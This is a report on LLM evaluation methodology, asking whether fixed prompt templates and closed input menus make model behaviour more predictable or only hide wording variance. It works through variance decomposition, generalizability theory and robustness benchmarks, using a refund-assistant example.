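# Does constraining user inputs make AI models more predictable, or does it hide variance?

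## Fixed prompts, forms and menus: what is being constrained

A large language model continues a text one fragment at a time, and companies turn it into products by deciding which text goes in. Some products pass along whatever a user types. Many others restrict the user to a form or menu, and software builds the prompt from wording that a developer wrote beforehand. Researchers who evaluate models often impose a similar restriction by putting every question in one standard wording, which makes a test cost less to run and its scores easy to compare. In both settings, it is disputed whether the restriction makes the model's behaviour more predictable or only hides its variability.

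Errors by customer service assistants have consequences. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. Suppose an online shop builds three versions of an assistant that decides refund claims.

| Version | What the customer can send | What the developers fix | What still differs between customers |
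|---|---|---|---|
| Free chat box | Any text, over several turns | General instructions | Wording, conversation, order records, policy passages |
| Form | An order number and a short written reason | General instructions and the prompt's wording | The written reason, order records, policy passages |
| Closed menu | One of six buttons | General instructions, the prompt's wording and the six possible reasons | The button, order records, policy passages |

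The form and the menu both use a template, which is fixed prompt text with marked places, called slots, for content that differs from case to case. The shop's template might read, "A customer wants a refund for order [number]. The stated reason is [reason]. The answer must be approve, decline or refer to staff." Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, compare such templates to a "textual GUI", a graphical interface made of words, where users make a few clicks or fill in blanks instead of writing a full instruction.

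In this report, a case is one underlying question or task, whatever its wording. For example, a customer tells a shop with a 30-day limit that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid, but does so 31 days after buying it. A run is one execution of the model on one exact input. Customers can word the kettle case in hundreds of ways, and the shop can run the model hundreds of times on any one of them.

### What reaches the model

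Customers see little beyond their own message, but the model receives much more. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls all of this input "context". Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses the term for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model has when it produces an answer. The user's prompt is only a small part of the context, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

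The refund assistant's context begins with a system prompt, which contains the developers' standing instructions. The filled-in template follows or, in the chat version, the customer's message. If the exchange has run for several turns, the software adds the conversation history. It may also insert documents retrieved from the shop's files, such as the passage of the returns policy on damaged goods, and tool results, such as the order record from a database query. Anthropic's *Use prompt templates and variables* likewise separates static instructions from user input, retrieved content, account history and tool output.

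The closed menu therefore constrains one of several components. Two customers who press "arrived damaged" send the model different inputs, because their orders differ and the search may have returned different policy passages. Pan and colleagues describe a failure in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician acts on it, though no single component seems to have broken. An out-of-date returns policy would cause the same failure in the refund menu, however carefully the developers had worded the buttons.

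The typical prompt template in a real application fixes the instruction but accepts text of unknown length and content. Mao and colleagues collected 2,163 templates from open-source applications and sorted their slots by type. A language model did most of the sorting, with about 81 per cent accuracy. About half the templates (50.9 per cent) had a slot for the main material to process, such as a document or a piece of code. Short settings like a language or a username appeared in 43.4 per cent, a user's question in 24.5 per cent, and background such as chat history in 19.5 per cent. These shares overlap because one template can hold several slots.

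Fixed text such as a system prompt can be the same for all users on a given day, but the developer can change it for all of them overnight. Anthropic removed over 80 per cent of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, for newer models, with no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations.

Once the context is complete, the model produces its answer by sampling. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Suppose that at the deciding point "approve" has probability 0.7 and "decline" 0.3. The chance that ten customers with identical inputs all get the same decision is then about 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰). Developers have traditionally reduced this variation by lowering a setting called temperature; at zero, the software always takes the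 most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that even then, commercial services do not return the same output every time. Some models no longer offer the setting. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, ignores it, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

### Three things "predictable" can mean

A manager who wants the refund assistant to be predictable might mean that it should give the same answer whenever it gets the same input. We call this repeatability, and run-to-run variance reduces it.

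The manager might instead mean that the kettle case gets the same answer, or at least the same odds of each answer, however it is worded or formatted. Wording variance undermines this stability under rewording. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of one customer who writes "end my plan" and another who writes "cancel my subscription". They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, one of them a simulation of airline customer service with refunds, changes and cancellations. Paraphrasing lowered success substantially more for some models than for others, while most models coped well with injected faults such as failed tool calls.

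Finally, the manager might want a known failure rate, meaning an estimate, stated before launch with a margin of error, of the share of claims the assistant will get wrong. This rate applies to the claims as a group and doesn't guarantee the result for any one of them. Pan and colleagues hold that stating such a rate requires a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence, which is valid only while those conditions stay materially the same. The conditions include the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of inputs and circumstances in use. When the inputs in use differ from those in training or testing, engineers call this distribution shift. It can happen even with a closed menu. A faulty batch of kettles, for example, can greatly change the mix of claims that customers submit through the same six buttons.

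Any one of these properties can exist without the other two. One assistant might always give the same reply to the same message, but approve the kettle claim when the customer asks for "my money back" and decline it when the customer asks to "reverse the charge". It is repeatable but unstable under rewording, and its failure rate is unknown until the shop finds out how customers phrase their claims. Another might approve the kettle claim with probability 0.7 whatever the wording. It is stable under rewording but not repeatable, and its failure rate is also unknown if nobody has tested it on a sample of real claims. A third might vary with both the run and the wording, but have been wrong on 4 per cent of a large random sample of real claims. As long as the mix of claims stays the same, the shop can expect about 40 errors in every thousand, though it can't predict which claims will be affected.

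The failure rate also conceals a difference that matters for repair. Let one assistant fail on the same 10 cases out of 100 every time, and let another fail on each of the 100 cases with probability 0.1. Both have a failure rate of 10 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues separate them with a score for each case, (2p − 1)², where p is the probability of success on that case, and then average over cases. The first assistant scores 1, since p is always 0 or 1; the second scores 0.64. The shop could find the 10 bad cases and send them to staff, whereas the second assistant offers no such list. (Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" itself in a narrower sense, for whether an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success. That is useful for deciding when to call in a human, but it is a different thing from a failure rate known before launch.)

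An assistant can be predictable in all these ways and still be wrong. For example, if a shop's policy is to accept claims for opened boxes but its assistant declines every one, the assistant gives the same answer when a claim is repeated or reworded, and its failure rate on these claims is a predictable 100 per cent.

Experiments have measured how often consistent answers are wrong. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave 200 questions to four agents, models that search and retrieve documents in several steps, and ran each question ten times per agent. On identical inputs, the agents took between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions on average. They were right 82 to 87 per cent of the time on questions where they took at most two different paths, and 41 to 65 per cent of the time where they took four or more. But on 5.5 to 10 per cent of the questions, an agent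 kept to one or two paths and its majority answer was still wrong. Such errors made up 61 per cent of all errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent of the four, and 25 per cent of those by Llama 3.1 70B, the least consistent. Some of them were counted as errors only because the scoring rejected some correct answers to the hardest questions for their spelling. Even so, the contrast between the models means that the more repeatable a model is, the less its remaining errors will show up when someone runs it again. Taking a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points.

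Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar results for contracts in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*. They asked models whether a given statement follows from a contract, contradicts it or does not appear in it, and put each question twelve times in four different layouts. On 93 contracts, between 8 and 20 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong, depending on the model. Jev, which takes structured multiple-choice questions instead of free prompts, had the highest share of wrong answers. It was unanimous on 84 contracts and right on 67 of those, while Claude Sonnet 5 was unanimous on 76 and right on 70. Ranking systems by how often they agree with themselves can therefore put the less accurate one first. The comparison does not show that a menu-like interface causes errors, because Jev is also a different and cheaper model.

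### Enforced and assumed constraints

An enforced constraint is a limit on inputs that the system imposes, so nothing outside the limit can reach the model. An assumed constraint is one that testers or designers take for granted although nothing imposes it.

The refund menu's limit could be enforced or merely expected, and a customer looking at the screen could not tell which. It is enforced if the shop's server rejects every reason except the six on the buttons. If the server accepts any text, anyone who sends a request without using the web page can write their own reason. The form combines enforced and expected limits. The server may check that the order number exists, while the designers only expect the reason to be a sentence about a product, and a customer can paste in three paragraphs, a legal threat or an instruction addressed to the model. Testing a model with one standard wording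 does not limit what later users can type.

Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, advise developers to specify an application's permitted inputs. Their example of an input that makes no sense is a cake recipe given to an assistant for faulty internet connections. Such a specification gives testers a boundary to work with, but it does not stop users from entering something outside it.

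### The case for narrowing, and the case against

Mock and colleagues argue for constraint on the grounds that it makes testing feasible. A general-purpose model takes on an open-ended number of tasks in an unlimited number of fields, so no evidence could show that it "can do everything". When an application has a defined task and defined inputs, developers can collect test data that cover its domain, set target values and check whether the application meets them. On this view, the refund menu is more predictable than the chat box because there is less to predict. Templates also help, since testers can hold the wording constant and try many slot contents, which Anthropic lists among their benefits.

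A template also lets the developer choose a wording that works and give it to everyone. Mao and colleagues tested 15 filled-in templates that required output in JSON, a format other software can read, and Llama 3 70B returned clean JSON 40 per cent of the time. Adding one sentence that forbade any other text raised that to 100 per cent, and raised GPT-4o's rate from 87 to 100 per cent. The models are old and the test was small, but few customers typing into a chat box would think to add such a sentence. Work by Rabanser and colleagues hints at the same effect on a larger scale. They found that over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved moderately on a customer-service benchmark and hardly at all on a more open-ended one. They suggest that more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, though they acknowledge that other differences between the benchmarks could explain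 the gap.

Sceptics reply that a template leaves the model as sensitive to wording as it was before, and that a test using a single wording cannot detect this sensitivity. The most direct comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues. For each of 30 contract questions, they sent one request twelve times, and separately sent twelve requests spread across four layouts of the same question. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all twelve times on 29 questions when the request was fixed, but on only 23 when the layout varied. Testing only the fixed request would therefore have made the model look almost perfectly consistent. Average accuracy did not reveal the difference, since it was 82.5 per cent with the fixed request and 85.3 per cent with the varied layouts.

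Defenders of templates can cite the same figures. If the shop can guarantee that only the fixed request reaches the model, its customers will see the consistency of 29 out of 30, and the result for varied layouts does not apply to its product. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the constraint is enforced or assumed, and whether the slots were tested with content like what customers will enter.

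The answer matters most when someone has to make a safety case for the system in advance. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use and setting. The people making it can test only a sample of inputs. If they can assume that people will use the refund assistant in one fixed way, a modest sample can support a claim about every refund it will decide.

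## What happens to variance when the wording is held fixed

Moving the refund assistant from a chat box to a fixed template will probably make its answers look more consistent. Whether the assistant has become more predictable depends on what happened to the variation. To find out, statisticians divide the variance of the outcomes into parts that come from the cases, the wording and chance in each run.

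### Splitting the variance into three parts

Let Y be 1 when the assistant decides a claim correctly and 0 when it doesn't. The variance of Y is its average squared distance from its mean. Let p(c, w) be the probability of a correct decision on case c in wording w across repeated runs. The accuracy on case c, q(c), is the average of p(c, w) over the wordings of that case, weighted by how often customers use them. The overall accuracy, m, is the average of q(c) over all cases.

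Suppose that approval is the correct decision for the kettle with the cracked lid. The assistant approves it with probability 0.9 when customers ask for "my money back" and 0.5 when they ask to "reverse the charge". If these are the only two wordings and equally common, q for the kettle is 0.7. Let m be 0.8. When the assistant gets "reverse the charge" right, the outcome lies 0.2 above the overall mean, and that distance breaks down as follows:

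1 − 0.8 = (1 − 0.5) + (0.5 − 0.7) + (0.7 − 0.8)

This run went better than the input's average (+0.5), the wording works worse than the kettle's average wording (−0.2), and the kettle is harder than the average case (−0.1). Now square such distances and average them over all cases, wordings and runs. The cross-products cancel, because each kind of deviation averages zero around the mean it starts from. Three squared terms remain, and the result is the law of total variance applied twice:

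Var(Y) = C + W + R

- C, the case-difficulty part, is the variance of q(c) across cases.
- W, the wording variance, is the variance of p(c, w) across the wordings of one case, averaged over all cases.
- R, the run-to-run variance, is p(c, w) × (1 − p(c, w)), averaged over all cases and wordings.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) derive the same split in *Brittlebench* for a test that rewords benchmark questions without changing their answers. They ran each input only once, so they could not separate R from W, and they treat their wording figure (up to half of the total for some models) as an upper limit. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) splits the total into "data variance", which comes from differences between questions, and "prediction variance", which comes from different answers to the same question. If an evaluator uses only one wording for each question,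 this two-part split has no separate term for W.

For right-or-wrong outcomes, total variance depends only on accuracy. Since Y is either 0 or 1, Y² equals Y, so the mean of Y² is m and the variance is m − m², or m(1 − m). An assistant that is right 70 per cent of the time has a total variance of 0.21, whether its errors come from hard cases, awkward wordings or chance. A template can lower the total only by changing accuracy. Fixing a wording of average accuracy leaves the total at 0.21, while fixing one that is right 90 per cent of the time lowers it to 0.09, which is a real improvement.

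### Ten cases under one template

With a single template, each case has only one value of p(c, w), so W is zero by construction. If the template's accuracy equals the average over all wordings, the total variance is unchanged, so C and R together must increase by the former value of W.

Suppose an assistant with no run-to-run noise judges ten claims, each under the same ten wordings, and decides each claim correctly under seven of them. It gets claim 1 wrong under wordings 1, 2 and 3, claim 2 wrong under wordings 2, 3 and 4, and so on to claim 10, which it gets wrong under wordings 10, 1 and 2. Every claim has an accuracy of 0.7, so none is harder than another and C is 0. Within each claim, p is 1 for seven wordings and 0 for three, which gives a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

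The shop now fixes wording 1. Claims 1, 9 and 10 fail every time and the other seven succeed every time.

| Part of the variance | Customers use all ten wordings | Only wording 1 reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Case difficulty (C) | 0 | 0.21 |
| Wording (W) | 0.21 | 0 |
| Run-to-run (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The template makes the answers perfectly consistent, but three in ten are still wrong. In the chat box, every customer had a 30 per cent chance of a wrong decision, and a customer who got one could try another wording at random and succeed seven times in nine. Under the template, the errors all fall on the same three customers, who cannot get a correct decision by rewording their claims. The shop can at least list those claims (1, 9 and 10) and send them to staff.

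But the list of bad claims is specific to wording 1. If the developers later switch to wording 4, claims 2, 3 and 4 will now fail and claims 1, 9 and 10 will succeed, but accuracy will stay at 70 per cent, so a test that compares only accuracy will show no change. In the table, "case difficulty" under a single template therefore includes the effect of that template's wording on each case.

Wording variance can arise because some templates are more accurate on average than others, and because different templates fail on different cases. The second source, the template-case interaction, makes up all of W in the example, since all ten wordings score 70 per cent. When a developer fixes one template, the interaction becomes part of C. (With run-to-run noise, this holds on average over the templates the developer might have chosen; a particular template may also be more or less noisy than the rest.)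 Differences in average accuracy become a constant shift in the score and do not appear in the measured variance. A developer who happens to pick a template five points better than average sees a higher score, with no sign that the wording produced it.

### Why more runs and more cases don't help

Three assistants can each be 70 per cent accurate on the ten claims in different ways. The first gets the same three claims wrong in any wording. The second is the wording-sensitive assistant from the example. The third is erratic and decides each claim correctly with probability 0.7, however the customer words it.

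| Assistant | Variance across all wordings | Results when testers repeat one template many times |
|---|---|---|
| Three hard claims | All 0.21 is case difficulty | Seven claims always right, three always wrong |
| Wording-sensitive | All 0.21 is wording | Seven claims always right, three always wrong |
| Erratic | All 0.21 is run-to-run | Every claim right in about 70 per cent of runs |

Repeating the template identifies the erratic assistant immediately, but it can't distinguish the other two, which give identical results on every run. Enlarging the test to 10,000 claims doesn't help, because both would then get about 7,000 claims right every time and 3,000 wrong every time. Testing a second wording would distinguish them in one round.

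Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, makes the same point about models that grade other models' answers. In a pilot with 20 answers, a judge gave identical scores on two occasions, so its reliability coefficient was 1.000, as it would have been however bad the judge was. Zhu then simulated a judge that is deterministic for any given phrasing of its instructions but changes its scores when the phrasing changes. Across simulated studies that each used 210 answers and three phrasings, the estimated wording variance averaged 0.177, close to the true value of 0.175. Individual estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.183, because three phrasings are a small sample.

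Some reliability statistics hide a judge's errors even more. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists and computed KR-20, a standard measure of internal consistency, on the 180 answers with usable verdicts. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts, 4.72 per cent of which were wrong, and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. In a simulation with the same error rate, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. A single judge using a single prompt provides no other verdicts for comparison, so its errors can't be separated from the apparent differences between answers and between checklist points, just as the template's errors couldn't be separated from case difficulty above.

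Average scores have a related problem. Suppose testers put N cases in V wordings and run each input K times. Write A for the variance of the templates' average accuracies and I for the template-case interaction, so that W = A + I. The squared standard error of the overall score is then

C/N + A/V + I/(N × V) + R/(N × V × K)

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a longer formula of this kind, with further terms for the choice of judge and temperature. More runs shrink only the R term. More cases shrink every term except A/V, which shrinks only with more wordings. With a single template, V is 1, so A stays at full size however long the test is.

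Suppose accuracy averages 70 per cent over all wordings, and the accuracies of individual templates have a standard deviation of three percentage points. A test of 100 cases under one template has a standard error of about 5.5 points, whereas case sampling alone would give 4.6. With 10,000 cases, the case-sampling error falls below half a point, but the full standard error is still about 3. An evaluator who accounts only for case sampling would report a 95 per cent interval of roughly ±0.9 points. If template accuracies follow a bell curve, such intervals would contain the average accuracy over wordings only about 23 per cent of the time.

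This failure gets worse as the test gets bigger. Messing found this in a simulation that used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, but replaced the voters with model judges. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage at 100 comparisons, but at 2,000 the nominal 95 per cent intervals covered the target only 78 per cent of the time. Both the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt contributed to the shortfall. Messing also notes that the published error figures for MLE-bench, PaperBench and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which all test AI agents, reflect repeated runs of the same tasks, and advises readers to treat these figures as lower bounds.

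### Generalizability theory

Psychologists and educators faced this problem with human examiners long before language models. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, describe a clinical exam in which a student's mark depends on the examiner, the actor who plays the patient and the medical case. The usual reliability figure, Cronbach's alpha, almost always reflects only the sampling of questions. Generalizability theory separates the sources of error, called facets. A generalizability study estimates the variance from each facet, and a decision study uses these estimates to predict how reliable a planned exam would be with, say, two examiners and eight cases. Tavakol and Brennan stress that no rule determines which facets to include and that the investigator has to justify the choice.

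The theory summarises reliability in a coefficient between 0 and 1:

signal variance / (signal variance + error variance)

The signal is the variance between the things being scored, after averaging over every condition the investigator accepts as equivalent. What counts as error depends on which conditions the investigator lets vary, so the same scores can have several reliability coefficients.

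Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies this to language models that rate written requests by learners of English. The data are simulated. In the simulation, 120 learners ask a professor for more time, and three models score each request from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the same scoring guide and five runs of each combination, which makes 7,200 ratings. For any single pairing of prompt and model, agreement across the five runs was between 0.91 and 0.94, which most researchers would call excellent. Once prompts and models counted as sources of error, the coefficient for one rating was 0.74. The variances that Kishore reports explain the gap:

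| Source of variance | Size | When only runs vary | When prompts and models vary too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between requests, averaged over prompts and models | 1.089 | Signal | Signal |
| Prompts rank the requests differently | 0.052 | Signal | Error |
| Models rank the requests differently | 0.154 | Signal | Error |
| Particular prompt-model pairs rank them differently | 0.072 | Signal | Error |
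| Run-to-run variation and residual | 0.108 | Error | Error |
| Coefficient | | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The five variances add up to 1.475 in both columns. Comparing runs of one configuration counts three sources of disagreement, which total 0.278, as signal. In the same way, fixing wording 1 caused the refund assistant's wording variance to be counted as case difficulty.

Models contribute more to the drop from 0.93 to 0.74 than prompts do. A team that uses only one model can legitimately count that model's own ranking as signal. Applying Kishore's treatment of fixed models to a single model gives (1.089 + 0.154) / 1.475, or 0.84, so a little under half of the drop remains when only the wording can change. These figures ignore differences in overall severity, which matter when a score has to clear a pass mark. Including severity lowers Kishore's coefficient for a single rating from 0.74 to 0.67.

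In this simulation, running one configuration five times raises the coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88. Kishore chose the sizes of the variance components in advance, and they may be quite different in real models. These coefficients therefore don't carry over to real data, though the method of calculating them does.

Two practical difficulties do carry over. Estimating a variance from four prompts is imprecise. Kishore's 95 per cent interval for differences in severity between prompts runs from 0.016 to 0.996, so Kishore recommends six to ten wordings. Someone must also decide which wordings count as the same task. A paraphrase that adds a scoring criterion is a different instrument, and including it inflates the wording variance, while near-identical paraphrases conceal it. Messing excluded one prompt that had dropped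 the instruction to answer with a letter, because many of the responses were cut off. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance related to prompts from 2.7 to 70 per cent.

A high reliability coefficient also doesn't make the scores correct. Kishore built a preference for long answers into the simulated models, which added 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. This preference showed up only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each request. The reliability figures did not reveal it, nor did the models' close agreement with human raters.

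### A medical study with one prompt

Published evaluations often fix the wording on purpose. In *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension*, Gökçay Canpolat, Baş Aksu and colleagues (2026) compared three models on cases of high blood pressure with an identifiable cause, such as a hormone-producing tumour. They wrote ten patient descriptions and one standard prompt intended "to minimize prompt-induced variability". They submitted each description once to each model, on a single day in February 2026. Three senior clinicians rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five criteria, without knowing which model wrote each one.

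Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 6.63, GPT-5.2 averaged 5.82 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 5.27. Claude ranked first on nine of the ten patients. GPT-5.2 led by 6.33 to 6.07 on the other, a patient with an overactive adrenal gland.

In the notation above, N is 10 and both V and K are 1. The 90 evaluations are three clinicians' readings of 30 answers, so agreement between the clinicians shows how consistently people read a given answer, not how much a model's answers vary. With one answer per model, nobody can tell whether GPT-5.2 led on the adrenal patient because of the patient, the prompt or the luck of one run. Claude's nine wins are better evidence against luck, because separate runs would be unlikely to favour the same model so often by chance. They are weaker evidence against an effect of wording, because all ten patients shared the same prompt. If its instruction to act as a "board-certified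 specialist" suited Claude, it could have helped Claude in every case.

Gökçay Canpolat and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure variation between runs and say readers should interpret the results in the context of this prompting strategy. They defend submitting each input once as realistic, because clinicians typically ask once and use the answer. That is a fair reason to run each input once when estimating average quality, but it doesn't justify testing a single wording, because clinicians who use these models write their own prompts.

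In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave three models 518 medical exam questions and 90 real cases of rare disease under five prompts. They ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 912,000 answers. Following draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, they measured both repeatability and reproducibility, which is agreement under different, specified conditions. Neither correlated with diagnostic accuracy. The five prompts asked for different styles of reasoning, such as intuitive or probabilistic, so the study measured sensitivity to broader changes than paraphrase. But unlike the hypertension study, it could compare variation within a prompt with variation between prompts.

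### Two meanings of accuracy

Whether the missing wording term matters depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two such quantities for test questions. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the test.

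The best estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are often nearly the same, but their uncertainty differs. With wording 1 and no run-to-run noise, the refund assistant's benchmark accuracy on the ten claims is 70 per cent with no margin of error, because running the test again would give the same result. As an estimate of its accuracy on other claims of the same kind, 70 per cent has a standard error of √(0.21/10), or about 14 percentage points. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could therefore conclude that one model is better when the evidence shows only that it did better on those questions.

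NIST also gives an example in which equal accuracy conceals different kinds of variation. A set of models averaged roughly 83 per cent on each of two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether logical arguments were valid. The total variance of the pooled right-or-wrong answers was therefore about 0.14 for each task. More of that variance lay between questions on the table problems, where the models answered each question more consistently across attempts than they did on the logic problems. If each question appears in only one wording, the variation between questions will include any differences in how wording affects particular questions (the template-case interaction).

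The choice between a fixed set and a wider population applies to wordings as well as questions. Combining the two choices gives three targets that matter for the refund assistant:

| What the shop wants to know | What the margin of error must include |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on these test claims under this template | Run-to-run variance |
| Accuracy on future claims under this template | Run-to-run variance and differences between claims, including template-case interaction |
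| Accuracy on future claims in whatever words customers choose | All of these, plus differences in average accuracy between wordings |

A test that uses only one template contains no data on how results differ between wordings. It can provide a margin of error for that template, on the test claims or on future ones, but not for customers' free wording.

### When one wording is enough

*Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* uses generalizability theory, and defines a facet as fixed when the study includes every condition to which one wants to generalise, and as random when other conditions could have taken their place. Kishore applies this distinction to models. Treating the three simulated models as a fixed panel raises the coefficient for the full set of four prompts and three models from 0.93 to 0.98. Kishore accepts the higher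 figure only for the narrower claim that the scores describe what this panel judges, and asks researchers to state which claim they are making.

For the refund assistant, wording is a fixed facet if the template is the only wording the model will ever receive. Adding wording variance to the margin of error would then overstate the shop's uncertainty. Messing reports that when the target is a fixed panel, intervals designed to generalise to new judges and temperatures have 99 to 100 per cent coverage, above the nominal 95 per cent.

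The cases are still a sample. Wang allows evaluators to ignore variation between questions only when they care about one specific set, as in a driving theory test with published questions, and future refund claims are not such a set. The shop therefore has to test its one template on enough claims to support the failure rate it wants to state. If it also wants to know how often customers with identical claims will get different decisions, it has to run some claims repeatedly.

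The form with a written reason does not meet the condition. Its instructions are fixed, but the same case can be described as "arrived cracked" or "lid broken when I opened the box", so some wording variance remains and the test must sample it. The closed menu meets the condition for the reason if the form accepts only the listed options. Even then, the result holds only for the template the shop tested. If the developers replace wording 1 with wording 4, they need to repeat the test, because the staff who handle claims 1, 9 and 10 will not be looking at claims 2, 3 and 4.

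## How much wording still changes what models do

In the ten-claim example, rewording could change the decision on any claim from right to wrong. Researchers disagree about how far real models behave like this, and published estimates of the share of variation due to wording range from under 1 per cent to about half.

Early studies found large effects. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only prompt details such as separators, capital letters and spaces, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. In 2024, Moran Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks with paraphrased instructions and found that the choice of paraphrase could change which model performed best. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh's 2026 master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, describes both studies and a third, by Cao and colleagues, in which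 the best prompt for Llama-2-70B-chat beat the worst by 45 points.

All of these models are old. Many researchers assumed that larger models with more training would stop reacting to such details, and Romanou and colleagues built Brittlebench partly to test this.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

The October 2026 version of Brittlebench draws on eight public benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, one contains school mathematics problems and one contains programming tasks. Romanou and colleagues altered the prompts in four ways:

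- Word-level changes include typos, split or merged words, missing minor words and extra spaces.
- Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase.
- Paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, reword the question.

A change qualified if the correct answer stayed the same and the prompt still contained everything needed to find it. A model checked samples of every type, and three experts also checked the riskiest types. The changed prompts kept all the crucial information in 99.8 per cent of the cases.

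The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most damaging change of each type, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
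| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Each figure takes the worst of several results, so it overstates the loss from a typical change, and chance alone would produce a small loss. Even so, the two commercial models did little better in the word-level column than models a fraction of their size. Padding mostly hurt the open-weight models (those anyone can download), and the smallest Llama lost the most. Paraphrasing lowered scores by about a point or less for every model except GPT-5, which Romanou and colleagues ran with minimal reasoning. It might have done better with full reasoning.

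However, writing out its reasoning before answering reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from typos, missing words and extra spaces only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Errors also compound. Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B with pairs of changes to the prompts in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects, and some pairs lowered its score by about 45 points. A customer typing a refund claim on a phone could easily make two kinds of mistake in one message.

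A single change also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 per cent of comparisons, though one swap between two closely matched models was enough to count. Rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, better shows how large the shifts were. It was 0.87 to 0.91 after word splits or spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 to 0.67 after padding with quotation marks or line breaks.

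Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in right and wrong answers for most of the open-weight models, and for more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because they include any run-to-run variance. The commercial models' share is also a fraction of a smaller total variance, because they made fewer errors.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out in 2025 and have successors, but layout still affected a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, in the contract experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

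### Errors in the marking

Some reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. If a test accepts only the letter B and a model replies with the text of option B, the test counts a correct answer as an error. Any prompt template that encourages such replies then looks worse than it is.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much this matters. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, with each question in 12 templates. The templates differed in the wording of the instruction, the labels on the options (letters or numbers) and how they asked for a reply. For most benchmarks, they marked the results in two ways. The traditional method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options or, for open questions, extracts the answer by fixed rules. In the alternative method, another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether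 the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the measured accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under the traditional method ranged from 25 to 90 per cent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model marked the answers, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became much steadier, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a harder science test, the correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On a set of mathematics problems, where the fixed rules could already recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave almost the same correlations. The problem is therefore rigid rules rather than automatic marking in general.

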